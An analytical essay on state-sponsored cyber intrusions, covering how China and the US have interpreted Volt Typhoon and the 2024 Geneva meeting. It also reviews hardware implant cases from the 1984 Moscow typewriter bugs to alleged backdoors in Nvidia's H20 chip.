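China's National Computer Virus Emergency Response Center (CVERC) presented the country's case in three reports in 2024, produced with an engineering laboratory and the security company 360. The first, *Volt Typhoon* (2024), appeared in April, two months after the American agencies published their full assessment. It argued that the evidence against China was insufficient and that the hackers had more in common with a ransomware gang, which locks victims' files and demands payment. According to CVERC, US agencies had invented the link to China to get more money from Congress, and Microsoft and other companies had gone along in the hope of government contracts. Lin Jian, a foreign ministry spokesman quoted in Global Times, a newspaper controlled by the Chinese Communist Party, identified the gang as Dark Power and said no state sponsored it.

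The investigators' findings don't fit a ransomware gang well, because a gang has to reveal itself to get paid and Volt Typhoon stayed hidden for years.

The second report, in July, cited an anonymous insider to claim that the American security company ThreatMon had recalled a publication under pressure from a US intelligence agency. According to The Record's *Chinese cyber agency accused of 'false and baseless' claims*, ThreatMon replied that CVERC had completely mischaracterised some changes to ThreatMon's report on Dark Power. The Record also noticed a careless error in the July report, which called Northwestern Polytechnical University, which China accuses the NSA of hacking, the "Northwestern Pyrotechnical University".

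The third report, published in October (CVERC, 2024), called Volt Typhoon "a political farce" and accused the United States of making its own attacks look like other countries' work. Mao Ning, another spokesperson, repeated this in the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Spokesperson's Remarks on Report Revealing Truths of US Hyping up* (2024). She said that Guam, supposedly a victim, was a base for American attacks on China and Southeast Asia, and that the United States had itself prepositioned access in internet equipment.

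The last accusation is harder to dismiss, given the reports of American code in Russia's grid. But CVERC was probably writing for other audiences too. SentinelOne's *China’s Influence Ops* suggests CVERC wanted to stir up the American debate over Section 702, a surveillance law, and to help push Microsoft's products out of Chinese government offices. CVERC's reports are therefore a poor guide to what Chinese officials would say about Volt Typhoon in private.

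### The Geneva meeting

Outsiders know about the meeting only from unnamed current and former US officials, who described it to The Wall Street Journal for *In Secret Meeting, China Acknowledged Role in U.S. Infrastructure Hacks* (2025). About a dozen representatives of the two countries met for half a day. The Americans said that China did not seem to understand how dangerous prepositioning in civilian infrastructure was, or how far the United States would view it as an act of war. They also wanted to convey their doubts that Xi Jinping and other Chinese leaders fully knew what the hackers were doing.

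Wang Lei, the foreign ministry's coordinator for cyber affairs, then made his remarks. According to the officials, he indicated that the hacking resulted from American military backing for Taiwan. Neither he nor his colleagues said directly that China was responsible. A former official called the remarks "indirect and somewhat ambiguous", but said most of the American delegation took them as a tacit admission and a warning about Taiwan. The remarks startled the Americans, who were used to their Chinese counterparts accusing them of imagining things or blaming criminals.

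The Journal wrote in its headline that China "acknowledged" its role, which is stronger than what the officials described. Bruce Schneier's blog post about the article has a more accurate title, *China Sort of Admits to Being Behind Volt Typhoon* (2025).

The Americans also had to work out what Wang wanted. He reportedly connected the hacking to existing US policy on Taiwan. They concluded that China wanted to scare the United States out of joining a future war over the island, which is a different demand because the United States could stay out of a war and still sell Taiwan weapons.

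The Americans may have mistaken a complaint about US policy for an explanation of the hacking. In the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson’s Remarks on U.S. Media’s Distorted and False Report* (2025), Lin Jian called the Journal's article "complete disinformation", but he also said China had told the United States that it opposed the use of cyber issues to interfere in its internal affairs, and that any attempt to use Taiwan to contain China would fail. Wang may have said something similar in Geneva, straight after the Americans had accused China of prepositioning. But most of the delegation had heard the whole exchange and knew what a normal Chinese denial sounded like, so their impression deserves some weight.

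Dakota Cary, a China specialist at SentinelOne, told the Journal that a Chinese official would probably not acknowledge the intrusions, even in private, without instructions from the top of Xi's government. Wang's rank supports this. Geopolitechs' *China's Top Cyber Diplomat Pushes Back Against U.S. Cyberattack Accusations* puts him somewhere between a division director and a deputy director-general, which is too junior to improvise a threat against the United States. But the argument works only if the remarks were an acknowledgement, since Wang would have needed no special permission to repeat an old complaint about Taiwan.

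A month later, Wang gave an interview to Chinese state television, which the foreign ministry published as *MFA Coordinator for Cyber and Digital Affairs Wang Lei Takes an Interview* (2025). He rejected the American accusations, saying the United States had blamed China "without providing any evidence", and said China had detected US attacks that endangered its own telecommunications, finance and transport. He also said China had explained to the Americans which systems its law treats as critical infrastructure. His public denial is consistent with a private warning, since a government can threaten a rival privately and deny everything in public, especially if it does not want to give the rival grounds for retaliation.

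### Disruption, leverage or warning

Most of the officials who testified in 2024 thought China would use Volt Typhoon's access during a war over Taiwan, mainly to slow down American forces. The US intelligence agencies' latest annual assessment, from March 2026, also describes cyber attacks as part of a war. It says the United States would probably face "significant but recoverable disruptions to its transportation sector" from Chinese cyber attacks if it intervened (quoted in The Washington Times, 2026). Transport is a natural target for an attacker who wants to delay troops and supplies. Recoverable disruptions would be milder than the widespread failures of water, telephones and pipelines that Jen Easterly described to Congress two years earlier. The assessment also says that Chinese leaders do not currently plan to invade Taiwan in 2027 and have no fixed timeline for unification.

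Tulsi Gabbard (2026), then director of national intelligence, gave a broader description when she presented the assessment to the Senate. She said that China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and ransomware groups would keep trying to get into American networks to collect intelligence, make money and "create options for future disruption". The previous year's assessment was more specific and named Volt Typhoon as a campaign to preposition access "for attacks during crisis or conflict", according to MeriTalk. CSO Online's *ODNI to CISOs on threat assessments* (2026) criticizes the 2026 edition for dropping this detailed tracking of named campaigns, and notes that the access does not disappear when the agencies stop describing it. But the government had not changed its view, as The Washington Times reported in May that a new official web page still warned of Chinese access that could "disrupt and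 destroy" American operational technology.

The assessment's passage on Taiwan deals with an invasion and, as Brian Hengesbaugh noticed in *Thought for the week*, leaves out the pressure China could apply without one. Others think such pressure is one of Volt Typhoon's purposes. *The Trump Administration’s Cyber Strategy Fundamentally Misunderstands China’s Threat*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, argues that China's access "could constrain U.S. decision-making in a future confrontation". On this account, an American president deciding whether to defend Taiwan would have to consider that China might cut off electricity in the United States.

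Most of the American delegation in Geneva thought that China was already applying pressure. The possible purposes of the intrusions differ partly in when Washington has to find out about them. A surprise attack on ports and railways works best if the Americans know nothing until it starts. Influencing a president's decision in a crisis requires them to know by the time the crisis comes, and a peacetime warning requires them to know now.

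China does not have to choose only one of these. On the podcast *Can Chinese Cyber Operations Be Deterred, with Dakota Cary* (Lostri, Cary and Patja, 2024), recorded before the Geneva meeting, Cary compared the access to missiles, which any military builds without planning to fire them immediately, so that its leaders have options and can decide later how to use them. Cary also cautioned that hackers who break in and then do nothing for months may just be waiting for another department to process their paperwork, though analysts tend to call them patient.

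### Strategic substitution

In *Strategic Substitution* (2022), Fiona Cunningham, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, proposes a theory of why China would want to threaten American society with cyber attacks. Cunningham starts from a problem every nuclear power has, which is how to use its military strength to coerce rivals without starting a nuclear war. Some states threaten to use nuclear weapons first, and others rely on conventional forces strong enough to win. In Cunningham's view, China instead chose to threaten escalation with cyber attacks, anti-satellite weapons and precise conventional missiles, while keeping its nuclear weapons for retaliation. If China used the non-nuclear weapons in a war over Taiwan, the United States would have to accept the damage, keep fighting with conventional forces, or be the first to use nuclear weapons.

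Cunningham traces the choice to two crises that showed Chinese leaders how little they could do to the United States. The first was the confrontation over Taiwan in 1995 and 1996, when they realised that a war there would probably involve American forces. The second was the American bombing of China's embassy in Belgrade in 1999, which Washington called an accident. Jiang Zemin, then China's leader, told the military to find more leverage urgently. Cunningham explains in *CLM Insights Interview with Fiona S. Cunningham* that military and defence-industry officials doubted that nuclear threats would be believed and thought that catching up in conventional forces would take too long. They recommended cyber and anti-satellite weapons because these were quicker to develop and threats to use them would be more credible.

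The theory predicts that China will prepare cyber attacks that would be felt across American society, chiefly for a war over Taiwan, and that top leaders will tightly control when to launch them. This helps explain the choice of a small town like Littleton, because being able to cut power to many such towns at once might frighten a president. Cunningham told The Wire China that disrupting critical infrastructure was "exactly the kind of thing" US officials believed China was trying to do with Volt Typhoon.

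The theory also predicts some communication, because a threat cannot influence an adversary that has never heard of it. "You do need to signal something to your adversaries", Cunningham said. Wang's remarks could have been such a signal. China does not officially admit to having offensive cyber capabilities, so an ambiguous hint in a private meeting may be about as much as its diplomats can offer. Under Cunningham's theory, China could also keep quiet for years and reveal what it can do once a crisis starts.

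Such tight control is harder to reconcile with the American suspicion that Xi might not know what the hackers were doing. Both could be true if Xi had to approve an attack but not every break-in that prepared for one. Then the hackers could gain much more access than Chinese leaders realised, and those leaders might underestimate how threatening it looked to Washington.

Cunningham has become less sure that the strategy works, and told The Wire China that it "just might not work". No serious crisis has tested it, and a victim of cyber attacks can still fight on or make nuclear threats of its own. Around 2010 Chinese leaders realised that China had become vulnerable too, and began to worry that their military's cyber operations would rebound on them. More recently, Chinese analysts have studied Russia's "lackluster" cyber attacks in Ukraine to see whether such operations are useful for coercion.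 China also has to guess how much damage the United States would tolerate. Cunningham thinks it may underestimate American resolve, because its leaders find it hard to judge how much Washington thinks its wider reputation depends on Taiwan.

Recent Iranian operations give some idea of what attacks on utilities can achieve. According to *Changing China's Cyber Calculus* (Segal and Ferren, 2026), at least 12 American states reported in July 2026 that industrial controllers at water utilities had been attacked. Operators in several states reportedly lost control of their equipment, and water pressure fell. The next month The Telegraph reported that Iranian hackers had shut down a British power plant for four days. China could presumably do more damage, and in more places at once. But a government that thought Taiwan worth a war would probably not abandon it over a few days without power or water.

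### Evidence against a deliberate warning

The main reason to doubt that China broke in to send a warning is that the hackers tried to stay hidden, even after they were exposed. A warning is still possible, because a government can reveal that it has access while hiding each way in, as the United States seems to have done in 2019. But Chinese officials would then have had to deliver the warning themselves, and there is no public sign that they did so before Geneva.

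By then, the American agencies had been describing Volt Typhoon in public for a year and a half. Wang revealed very little by hinting at something they already believed, and he did so only after the Americans had raised the subject. A state that had built the access mainly as a warning could have spoken up years earlier, when the news would have made a stronger impression.

Wang's explanation may also differ from the hackers' original reason for breaking in. The Chinese delegation linked years of intrusions to growing US support for Taiwan. But the hackers had been in some networks since at least early 2019, and nobody outside the Chinese government knows what their orders were then. Their first orders may have been to prepare for war in general, or to collect intelligence. Even if Xi personally approved Wang's remarks, that would only show what Xi wanted the Americans to believe in December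 2024.

Donald Trump was about to return to the White House at the time, and Cary suggested that Beijing wanted to send his administration a more direct signal about what getting involved over Taiwan would mean. Trump's transition team did receive a detailed summary of the meeting. The remarks were also a clearer warning than the American disclosure of 2019, because Wang at least named Taiwan, while the disclosure left Russia to guess what it should stop doing.

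China most likely built the access for use in a war and later tried to benefit politically from its discovery. Chinese leaders may well have expected the access to give them leverage too, but there is less evidence for that. The remarks in Geneva are better evidence of how China wanted to use Volt Typhoon after its exposure than of why the hackers broke in.

The Americans also gave a warning, which they described in two ways. The Journal's source said that the United States had stressed the extent to which it would view prepositioning itself as an act of war. In January 2025, Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, made a narrower threat when he spoke publicly about how the United States would respond if China "acted to disrupt" its infrastructure. Beijing would probably find the broader threat hard to take seriously, since China already had the access and the United States had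 not gone to war over it. Washington had also reportedly gained similar access to Russian infrastructure.

### Deterring the war or punishing the hacking

Lonergan and Poznansky wanted the United States to concentrate on deterring the war itself. But in February 2025, before news of the Geneva meeting came out, they also saw little that could stop Chinese hackers from attacking military bases and the infrastructure that serves them if Xi had decided to invade Taiwan and expected to fight the United States. The bases would therefore need backup systems. Cary mentioned plans to buy small nuclear reactors so that bases would not depend on local power companies.

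They thought that attacks on civilians might be easier to deter. China might worry that blackouts would make Americans angry and more willing to fight. The United States could also threaten to do the same to China. Mike Waltz, then Trump's national security adviser, had hinted at this. Or it could threaten something Chinese leaders value more, such as their control over information. But China would have to believe in advance that the United States could carry out the threat, and the United States might lose some of its access to Chinese systems by proving that it could.

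By September 2026, Ferren and colleagues had concluded that American efforts at deterrence had not changed China's behaviour. They want to make the break-ins themselves harder to carry out and to penalise China for them. They recommend hacking the Chinese groups and the infrastructure those groups use, asking courts to approve more operations like the one against the KV Botnet, and preparing sanctions and export controls with allies. They would also require technology companies to share what they know about Chinese campaigns, and hold companies liable for selling insecure products.

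The two sides disagree partly because they have different views of what the access is for. Lonergan and Poznansky expect it to matter in a crisis or war, so they focus mostly on preventing one. Ferren and colleagues believe it also gives China leverage in peacetime, in which case the United States should not wait for a crisis to deal with it. Neither policy depends on the Geneva remarks being a warning, although a president who believed they were might be more inclined to punish China or to reassure it about Taiwan.

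Cary doubts that any punishment would stop the break-ins. Leaked chats from iSoon, a Chinese hacking contractor, show people bragging about American indictments. Small utilities cannot be expected to keep out a military with tens of thousands of people working on such operations. Cary would rather American analysts work out when in a crisis China would use its access. The answer would help settle the argument about leverage, because if China would attack only after the fighting had started, the attacks would come too late to keep the United States out of the war.

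The operation against the KV Botnet is a mixed precedent for the takedowns that Ferren and colleagues want. The hackers presumably lost time and money to it, but they then relied more on Silent Train, which is harder to take down.

Both papers recommend helping American infrastructure recover more quickly from attacks, which would be useful regardless of what China intends. Ferren and colleagues warn that none of their proposals can work without enough government staff to carry them out. In April 2025, when the Journal reported on the Geneva meeting, the Trump administration was planning to dismiss hundreds of cybersecurity workers and had just fired the head of the NSA.

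## Hardware implants found or alleged, from embassy typewriters to Nvidia chips

A hidden device should be easier to interpret than Volt Typhoon's stolen passwords, because engineers can take it apart and see how it works. American engineers did this in 1984 with bugs from the US embassy in Moscow. But most later arguments about tampered hardware have been about devices that nobody has shown to the public.

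### The typewriters in Moscow

In August 1983 the NSA learned that a friendly government had found an advanced Soviet bug in equipment at one of its embassies. Crypto Museum identifies the government as France and the equipment as a teleprinter in Moscow. *Learning from the Enemy* (Maneki 2012), the NSA's own history of the affair, recounts how the agency's analysts went to examine the bug. They reasoned that only a large modern industry could have made the parts, so the Soviets had probably made more than one bug. They also reasoned that if the KGB would go to such lengths against a Western ally, it had surely done the same to the United States.

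In February 1984, President Reagan approved Project GUNMAN, a search for bugs in equipment from the US embassy in Moscow. The NSA planned to replace almost everything in the embassy that plugged into a wall. It would examine the old machines at its headquarters in Maryland, because a search in Moscow might have alerted the Soviets, who had a history of poisoning or otherwise injuring foreign technicians who investigated bugs. The ambassador learned of the plan from a handwritten note and told his staff that their equipment was being upgraded.

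The replacement equipment weighed about ten tons. Before shipping it, the NSA x-rayed and dismantled each item to have a record to compare with later. It sealed the equipment in plastic bags that the Soviets could not copy, and the staples in the outer wrapping had microscopic marks.

About 25 people searched the old equipment, many expecting to find a bug in the cipher machines. They found nothing there and moved on to the typewriters. On the evening of 23 July 1984, a technician noticed an extra coil on the power switch of an IBM Selectric and x-rayed the whole machine. The next morning the engineers argued about whether they had found a bug or just an unusual typewriter, since some models had memory that could explain the extra circuits. They decided it was a bug because someone had packed the circuits into a metal bar that ran the length of the machine and looked solid.

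The NSA found bugs in six of the 44 typewriters it had brought back. Inspectors it trained found seven more in the Moscow embassy and three in the Leningrad consulate.

A Selectric prints with a ball that has all the characters on it. Small arms turn and tilt the ball, with a different combination of movements for each character. The Soviets had replaced six of the arms with non-magnetic ones that had a strong magnet in the tip. Sensors in the bar detected the magnets moving, and a circuit converted each pattern into a four-bit code. The bug stored eight codes, then sent them to a nearby listening post in a short radio burst. Four bits allow only 16 combinations, far fewer than the characters on the ball, which may be why the Soviets could not always tell which key a typist had struck. The NSA concluded that they could likely have recovered the text using probability. The bug missed spaces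 and hyphens because neither moved the ball.

Espionage was the only plausible purpose. The circuit could record typing and transmit it, but it could not make the typewriter do anything, and a broken typewriter would have done the United States no real harm. The bug was also unlikely to be a warning, because the Soviets had taken great care to hide it. They could switch it off by remote control when inspectors came, and it transmitted in the same frequency band as their television stations. The engineers could be so sure of the bug's purpose partly because a typewriter does much less than a computer.

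Even so, the Americans never found out how much information they had lost. The first of the bugged typewriters had gone to Moscow in October 1976. The State Department routinely destroyed its inventory records every two years, so the FBI could not establish which offices the machines had been in or who had used them. Inspectors had also missed chances to find the bugs. In 1978 a technician x-rayed some of the embassy's typewriters, but only the parts connected with the power supply, and the bugs of that period ran on batteries. The same year inspectors found an antenna in the embassy's chimney but could not work out what it was for.

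The government responded as it would to a security failure. The State Department set up the Bureau of Diplomatic Security in November 1985, and in 1988 it built a facility to inspect and package office equipment before sending it abroad. The NSA expanded its work on seals and coatings that reveal tampering and began teaching people how to use them. The training was overdue. When one of the agency's chemists visited a US warship in 1984, the man in charge of the secret keys had already emptied them all out of their tamper-proof canister, and he told the chemist that the plastic bags it came in were very good for fish bait.

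### Routers altered in the post

The Soviets probably installed the bugs while their customs officials had the typewriters. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden showed in 2014 that the NSA had been doing something similar to other countries' network equipment.

*Stealthy Techniques Can Crack Some of SIGINT's Hardest Targets* (2010), an article in an internal NSA newsletter, describes how the agency intercepted equipment being shipped to its targets (interdiction). At a secret location, employees of TAO, the agency's hacking unit, fitted servers and routers with beacons, which are implants that later contact the agency over the internet. They then sent the equipment on to the target. In one case, a beacon contacted the agency after several months, and the NSA used the connection to break further into the device and survey the network around it.

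In this case the public has the NSA's own account and some photographs but no altered router to examine, whereas in GUNMAN the victim had the devices in Moscow and had to infer who had made them and how. One photograph shows people opening a box, and Techdirt's *Cisco Goes Straight To The President To Complain About The NSA* points out that the box bears the logo of Cisco, an American manufacturer. Cisco's *Customer Recommendations* noted that the document contained no information about particular products or about how the NSA implanted them, so a customer worried about a router had nothing specific to look for.

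Espionage is still the best explanation, since the author worked for an intelligence agency and was describing how it collected intelligence. But the author also valued these operations because they "pre-position access points into hard target networks". American officials later used almost the same word about Volt Typhoon to mean preparation for war. TAO's duties included providing access for authorised attacks as well as for spying. A beacon only opens a way in, so an engineer who found one before it contacted its operators would have learned that someone wanted access, but very little about why.

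The equipment's location could have made the discovery more alarming. A fuller version of the document, which Der Spiegel published in January 2015, identified the buyer in the successful case as Syria's state telecommunications company. The NSA had known that the equipment was for the country's internet backbone, and was delighted to find that it also carried a mobile phone network. As with Salt Typhoon, such access might allow disruption as well as spying. Nothing in the document connects the operation with Snowden's story that American hackers accidentally took Syria offline in 2012, but a Syrian official who found the beacon would have had reason to wonder whether the two were linked.

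Cisco suffered much of the commercial damage, although nothing in the document suggests that it helped with the interceptions. Its chief executive, John Chambers, complained to President Obama. According to *Cisco Shipping Equipment to Fake Addresses to Foil NSA Interception* (Schneier, 2015), the company also began sending some equipment to false addresses so that interceptors would not know which boxes to open. A government that finds an implant in a foreign product can't assume that the manufacturer, or even the manufacturer's country, put it there.

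### The Supermicro report

In October 2018 Bloomberg Businessweek published a cover story by Jordan Robertson and Michael Riley. *The Big Hack* reported that Chinese military agents had added spy chips to server boards made in China for Supermicro, an American company. The chips were supposedly not much bigger than a grain of rice, connected to the server's management controller, and could prepare the machine to accept new code from outside. According to the story, testers discovered them in 2015 when Amazon was considering buying a video company that used Supermicro servers, and the operation had reached almost 30 companies, including Apple.

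Robertson and Riley relied on 17 unnamed people to confirm the tampering and other parts of the story. They described the aim as long-term access to corporate secrets and sensitive government networks, which amounts to espionage. Bloomberg printed illustrations of the chip but published no altered board, no x-ray and no record of a server contacting its controllers.

Apple and Amazon denied the story in detail. Both said they had never found malicious chips in their servers, and Supermicro said it knew of no investigation. Within days, the US Department of Homeland Security and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said they had no reason to doubt the companies. Joe Fitzpatrick, a hardware security specialist named in the story, said on the podcast *Risky Business* that he was uneasy about it. He had explained to one of the reporters how such implants could work in theory, and was surprised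 that the attack in the story matched his examples so closely.

Supermicro then hired an outside firm to test its boards, including types it had sold to Apple and Amazon. In December 2018 Supermicro announced that the firm had found no malicious hardware. This was useful evidence but not conclusive, because Supermicro was paying for the tests and boards outside the sample could still have contained implants.

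The attack was technically possible. That same month Trammell Hudson, a security researcher, demonstrated a prototype that interfered with the memory of a Supermicro board's management controller from the space of a tiny component. But Bloomberg had reported an operation that reached dozens of companies, so there should have been many tampered boards to find. Security researchers had a strong incentive to look, because the first to produce one would have become famous. Bloomberg stood by its reporting and published a longer follow-up in 2021, which Supermicro also denied. The follow-up again came without a chip that others could examine.

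The central claim is therefore probably wrong, at least as Bloomberg described it. Some doubt remains because the evidence on both sides is hard to check. The companies had commercial reasons to deny the story, and most of their staff might not have known about a secret investigation. But Apple and Amazon are listed companies and would have taken a serious legal risk by knowingly issuing such specific false denials. British and American officials had no commercial stake, but they said only that they had no reason to doubt the companies, not that they had examined the servers.

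Supermicro's shares lost more than 40 per cent of their value on the day the story appeared, although its claims were unproven. A false report of an implant can therefore do much of the commercial harm of a true one, which may tempt rivals and governments to encourage such reports.

### Radios in solar inverters

On 14 May 2025 Reuters reported that American experts had found communication devices inside some Chinese-made solar inverters, which convert current from solar panels into a form the grid can use. The devices did not appear in the product documents. Over the previous nine months the experts had also found undocumented devices, including cellular radios, in batteries from several Chinese suppliers. Reuters cited two people familiar with the matter, who did not name the manufacturers. It could not determine how many machines the experts had taken apart.

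This case is stronger than Bloomberg's because someone probably had found real hardware. In August 2025 the US Federal Highway Administration warned in a security note, later reported by Reuters, that certain foreign-made inverters and battery systems contained undocumented cellular radios. It advised operators of solar-powered road signs, cameras and chargers to scan for them. The evidence that the radios existed was then no longer just the word of two unnamed people, but there was still no public technical report on what the radios could do.

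Their purpose is much harder to establish. Inverters normally have a remote connection so that manufacturers can update and maintain them. Utilities put firewalls between the inverters and the internet to control that connection. A cellular radio bypasses the firewall, so someone in China might be able to reach the inverter without the utility noticing. One of Reuters' sources called this a built-in way to physically destroy the grid.

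The radio alone was weak evidence for that conclusion. A manufacturer might fit the same communications board to several models and forget to list it, or want performance data for its own engineers. It might also leave the radio in a cheaper model because removing it would cost more. The US Department of Energy told Reuters that undocumented functions might not have been added with malicious intent, and that buyers needed to know what their equipment could do. China's embassy in Washington objected to what it regarded as smears against China's infrastructure achievements.

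To distinguish these explanations, an engineer would need to know what the radio connects to inside the inverter, which the reports did not include. A radio that can only report temperatures and power output is of little use to a saboteur, but an attacker could use one that can install new firmware or change the settings for how the inverter responds when the grid becomes unstable, whatever the manufacturer's reason for fitting it.

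Reuters also reported, citing its sources, that someone in China remotely disabled inverters in the United States and elsewhere in November 2024. The incident led to a commercial dispute between two suppliers, Sol-Ark and Deye. A grid operator who saw inverters shut down on a command from China might well think an attack had begun, even though the cause was commercial. The incident still showed that a company in one country could switch off equipment in another, and a government could order the company to do it again.

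Lithuania's parliament had already passed a law in November 2024 to block Chinese remote access to solar, wind and battery installations above 100 kilowatts. Because the law blocks access regardless of motive, it protects against spies, saboteurs and angry suppliers. But an undocumented radio would defeat it, because operators can only block the access routes they know about.

### China's inquiry into Nvidia's H20

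On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in its H20 chip. Nvidia had designed the H20 as a less powerful AI chip that it could sell in China under American export controls. The regulator made the allegation publicly, but did not say that its engineers had found an implant, or describe any test they had done.

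Its statement, translated in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025), gave other grounds. It said that serious security problems in Nvidia's chips had recently been exposed, but not what they were. It also said that American lawmakers had called for exported chips to have tracking and location features, and that unnamed American AI experts had said Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was already mature. The regulator told Nvidia to explain the risks of "vulnerabilities and backdoors" and to hand over supporting material. A backdoor is a hidden way around a system's normal security controls.

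The lawmakers' proposal was the Chip Security Act, which Bill Huizenga, a Republican congressman, and Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and former physicist, introduced in May 2025. It would require advanced chips to have "security mechanisms" to detect smuggling or exploitation, according to *Nvidia's Jensen Huang hauled before China's cyber cops* (Tang, 2025). The Trump administration's AI Action Plan, published the week before the summons, also recommended exploring location checks on advanced chips.

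The regulator did not identify its American experts, but Foster may have been one of its sources. Before introducing the bill, he told Reuters that much of the technology for tracking chips was already built into Nvidia's products, and independent specialists agreed. He also wanted rules to prevent chips that were not properly licensed from starting up. A Chinese official who read the interview could reasonably have concluded that American politicians wanted the power to disable chips in China and believed the hardware was nearly ready for it.

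But a location check does not give the person running it any control over the chip. A common proposal is to send the chip a message and time its reply. No signal travels faster than light, so if the reply arrives 10 milliseconds after the message was sent, the chip can be at most 1,500 kilometres away. The chip has to sign the reply with a secret key so that another machine can't answer in its place. A remote shutdown needs a further mechanism, such as firmware that won't start without a valid licence. Chips may contain components that would help with location checks or shutdowns, such as secure storage for keys, because those components also have ordinary security uses.

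The two features would also suggest different intentions. American officials wanted location checks to enforce export controls. That is neither ordinary espionage nor preparation for war, though an intelligence agency would certainly be interested in a list of where China keeps its AI chips. A hidden shutdown command would let the United States disable Chinese computing in a crisis. The regulator treated tracking and shutdown as one danger, which made a proposal in Congress sound more like a weapon already in place.

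### Nvidia's denial

Nvidia replied the same day that its chips had no back doors that would let anyone control them remotely. It soon published a longer statement, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, aimed as much at Washington as at Beijing. In it, Nvidia argued that a built-in kill switch would be a permanent flaw that hackers could exploit, and compared it to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake. The company also cited the Clipper chip, a 1993 encryption device that gave the US government a way to read users' messages. Researchers found basic flaws in the chip.

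The argument against kill switches is good, but it is about what Nvidia should do and can't show what is in the H20. The chip has billions of transistors and runs firmware that Nvidia controls. Chinese engineers could test for suspicious connections and examine whatever code they could obtain. If they found a working back door, they could prove the charge by demonstrating it. Nvidia can't prove its denial as simply, because testers who find no back door may just not know the command that opens it. It could give inspectors its source code, but that would reveal secrets that Chinese competitors would like to have, and Nvidia would still have to convince the inspectors that the code matched the chip.

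American officials made Nvidia's position harder. On 5 August 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, confirmed discussions about software or physical changes to chips for better location-tracking, according to Taipei Times (2025). A week later Reuters reported that US authorities had hidden trackers in some shipments of AI chips that they suspected would illegally end up in China. The trackers were in the packaging and sometimes inside servers made by Dell and Supermicro, according to a summary of the report in *US Reportedly Hid Trackers in Shipments to Monitor AI Chips* (Crouse, 2025).

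The US government had reportedly put undeclared tracking devices into Supermicro servers. According to Fortune (2025), the trackers were meant to help build cases against smugglers, and the authorities used them only in selected shipments under investigation. There is no sign that the trackers could interfere with the chips or that Nvidia was involved. But a Chinese data-centre engineer who found an unlisted American transmitter inside a server would have had a physical device to report, which the regulator did not. Without the news story, the engineer would have had trouble guessing that it was part of a smuggling investigation.

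### Security fears and trade

The timing of the summons suggests that Beijing also had commercial and political motives. The Trump administration had agreed to let Nvidia resume H20 sales about two weeks earlier, and *For Nvidia* (Chen 2025) notes that American and Chinese officials had held trade talks in Stockholm only days before the summons. Cabinet members Scott Bessent and Howard Lutnick had publicly described the H20 as far from Nvidia's best chip and said that selling it could limit the growth of Huawei, Nvidia's main Chinese rival. Geopolitechs reports that Chinese scepticism about the chip rose sharply after these remarks. If Beijing wanted Chinese companies to buy Huawei's chips instead, it could now cite security as a reason.

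The regulator had turned such a concern into a restriction before. In 2023 it ruled that Micron, an American maker of memory chips, had failed a security review, and some operators of Chinese critical infrastructure had to remove its products. The summons of Nvidia was much milder. It carried no penalty of its own, and even a finding against the company would probably have led to a fine of no more than 500,000 yuan, or about $70,000. The greater threat was that the regulator might open a full review.

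By August 2025 Chinese authorities had sent notices to a range of companies discouraging them from using the H20. Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025) reports that the advice was strongest for government and national security work. That emphasis is consistent with fear of a back door, since officials would want to protect the most sensitive systems first. It is also consistent with an industrial policy of favoring domestic suppliers, because the state can most easily direct its own contractors to them. Both motives lead to the same advice, so officials may not have needed to decide which mattered more.

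The regulator does not appear to have published any technical finding about the H20 since. China has meanwhile let in small numbers of a more powerful Nvidia chip, the H200. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that the first deliveries went to two internet companies, ByteDance and Tencent, in August 2026. Each company's American licence lets it buy a limited number of chips, reportedly up to 100,000, but most of them have to stay outside mainland China. The imports make it unlikely that Beijing considers every Nvidia chip an intolerable danger, though it could still think the risk acceptable in a private company's data centre and too high in a ministry's.

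The Chip Security Act has also advanced but has not become law. A House committee approved it in March 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). In the case named in the title, prosecutors had charged a Supermicro co-founder with smuggling Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers. Also in March, the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the bill's tracking requirements "potentially infeasible".

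In November 2026 Foster told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately said the opposite. According to a summary in Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), he said they responded in technical discussions with "yeah, of course we can do this" but never put it in writing. Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request for comment. The company had already released Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor their own chips and could indicate which country the chips are in.

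Foster's account is consistent with Nvidia's denial, because being able to add a feature doesn't mean the company has secretly added it. But the account makes the regulator's worry about future chips more reasonable than its allegation about the H20. If Congress passes the strictest form of the bill, new chips would have to signal their location when they come online. Chinese engineers would then find a real tracking mechanism whose purpose is stated in American law, but they would still have to work out whether it could do anything else.

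## What decided the reading across the cases

Governments have judged intrusions mainly by where the intruder was and what information could be gained there, and less by what the intruder could technically do. In a few cases, they relied on distrust of the suspected country instead of evidence.

| Case | Target and its value to a spy | What the victim or others found, and length of access | Disruption? | How it became public, and political context | Victim's reading | Response |
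|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moscow typewriters, 1984 | US diplomatic posts; high | Bugs that recorded typing; up to eight years | No | NSA's own history; Cold War | Espionage | Replaced equipment, tightened inspections |
| BYZANTINE CANDOR, 2009 | Chinese hackers' computers; high | NSA access; length unknown | No | Leaked documents; mutual spying | None known | None known |
| Dragonfly, 2012–17 | US energy companies; moderate | Malware, stolen logins, control-system documents; years | No | US alert and later charges; election interference, sanctions | Unclear, later preparation | Charges, reward, security advice |
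| Burlington Electric, 2016 | Office laptop; low | Connection to a suspect address | No | Officials told the press; expulsion of Russian diplomats | Attack on the grid, soon withdrawn | Public alarm, then correction |
| US code in Russia's grid, 2019 | Power grid; low | Reported malware; probes since 2012 | None known | US officials told the press; election interference | Played down in public | No visible retaliation |
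| Volt Typhoon, 2023 | Utilities, low; telephone companies, high | Stolen logins, one confirmed entry to controls; five years or more in places | No | Microsoft and allied agencies; Taiwan | Preparation | Botnet takedown, private warning |
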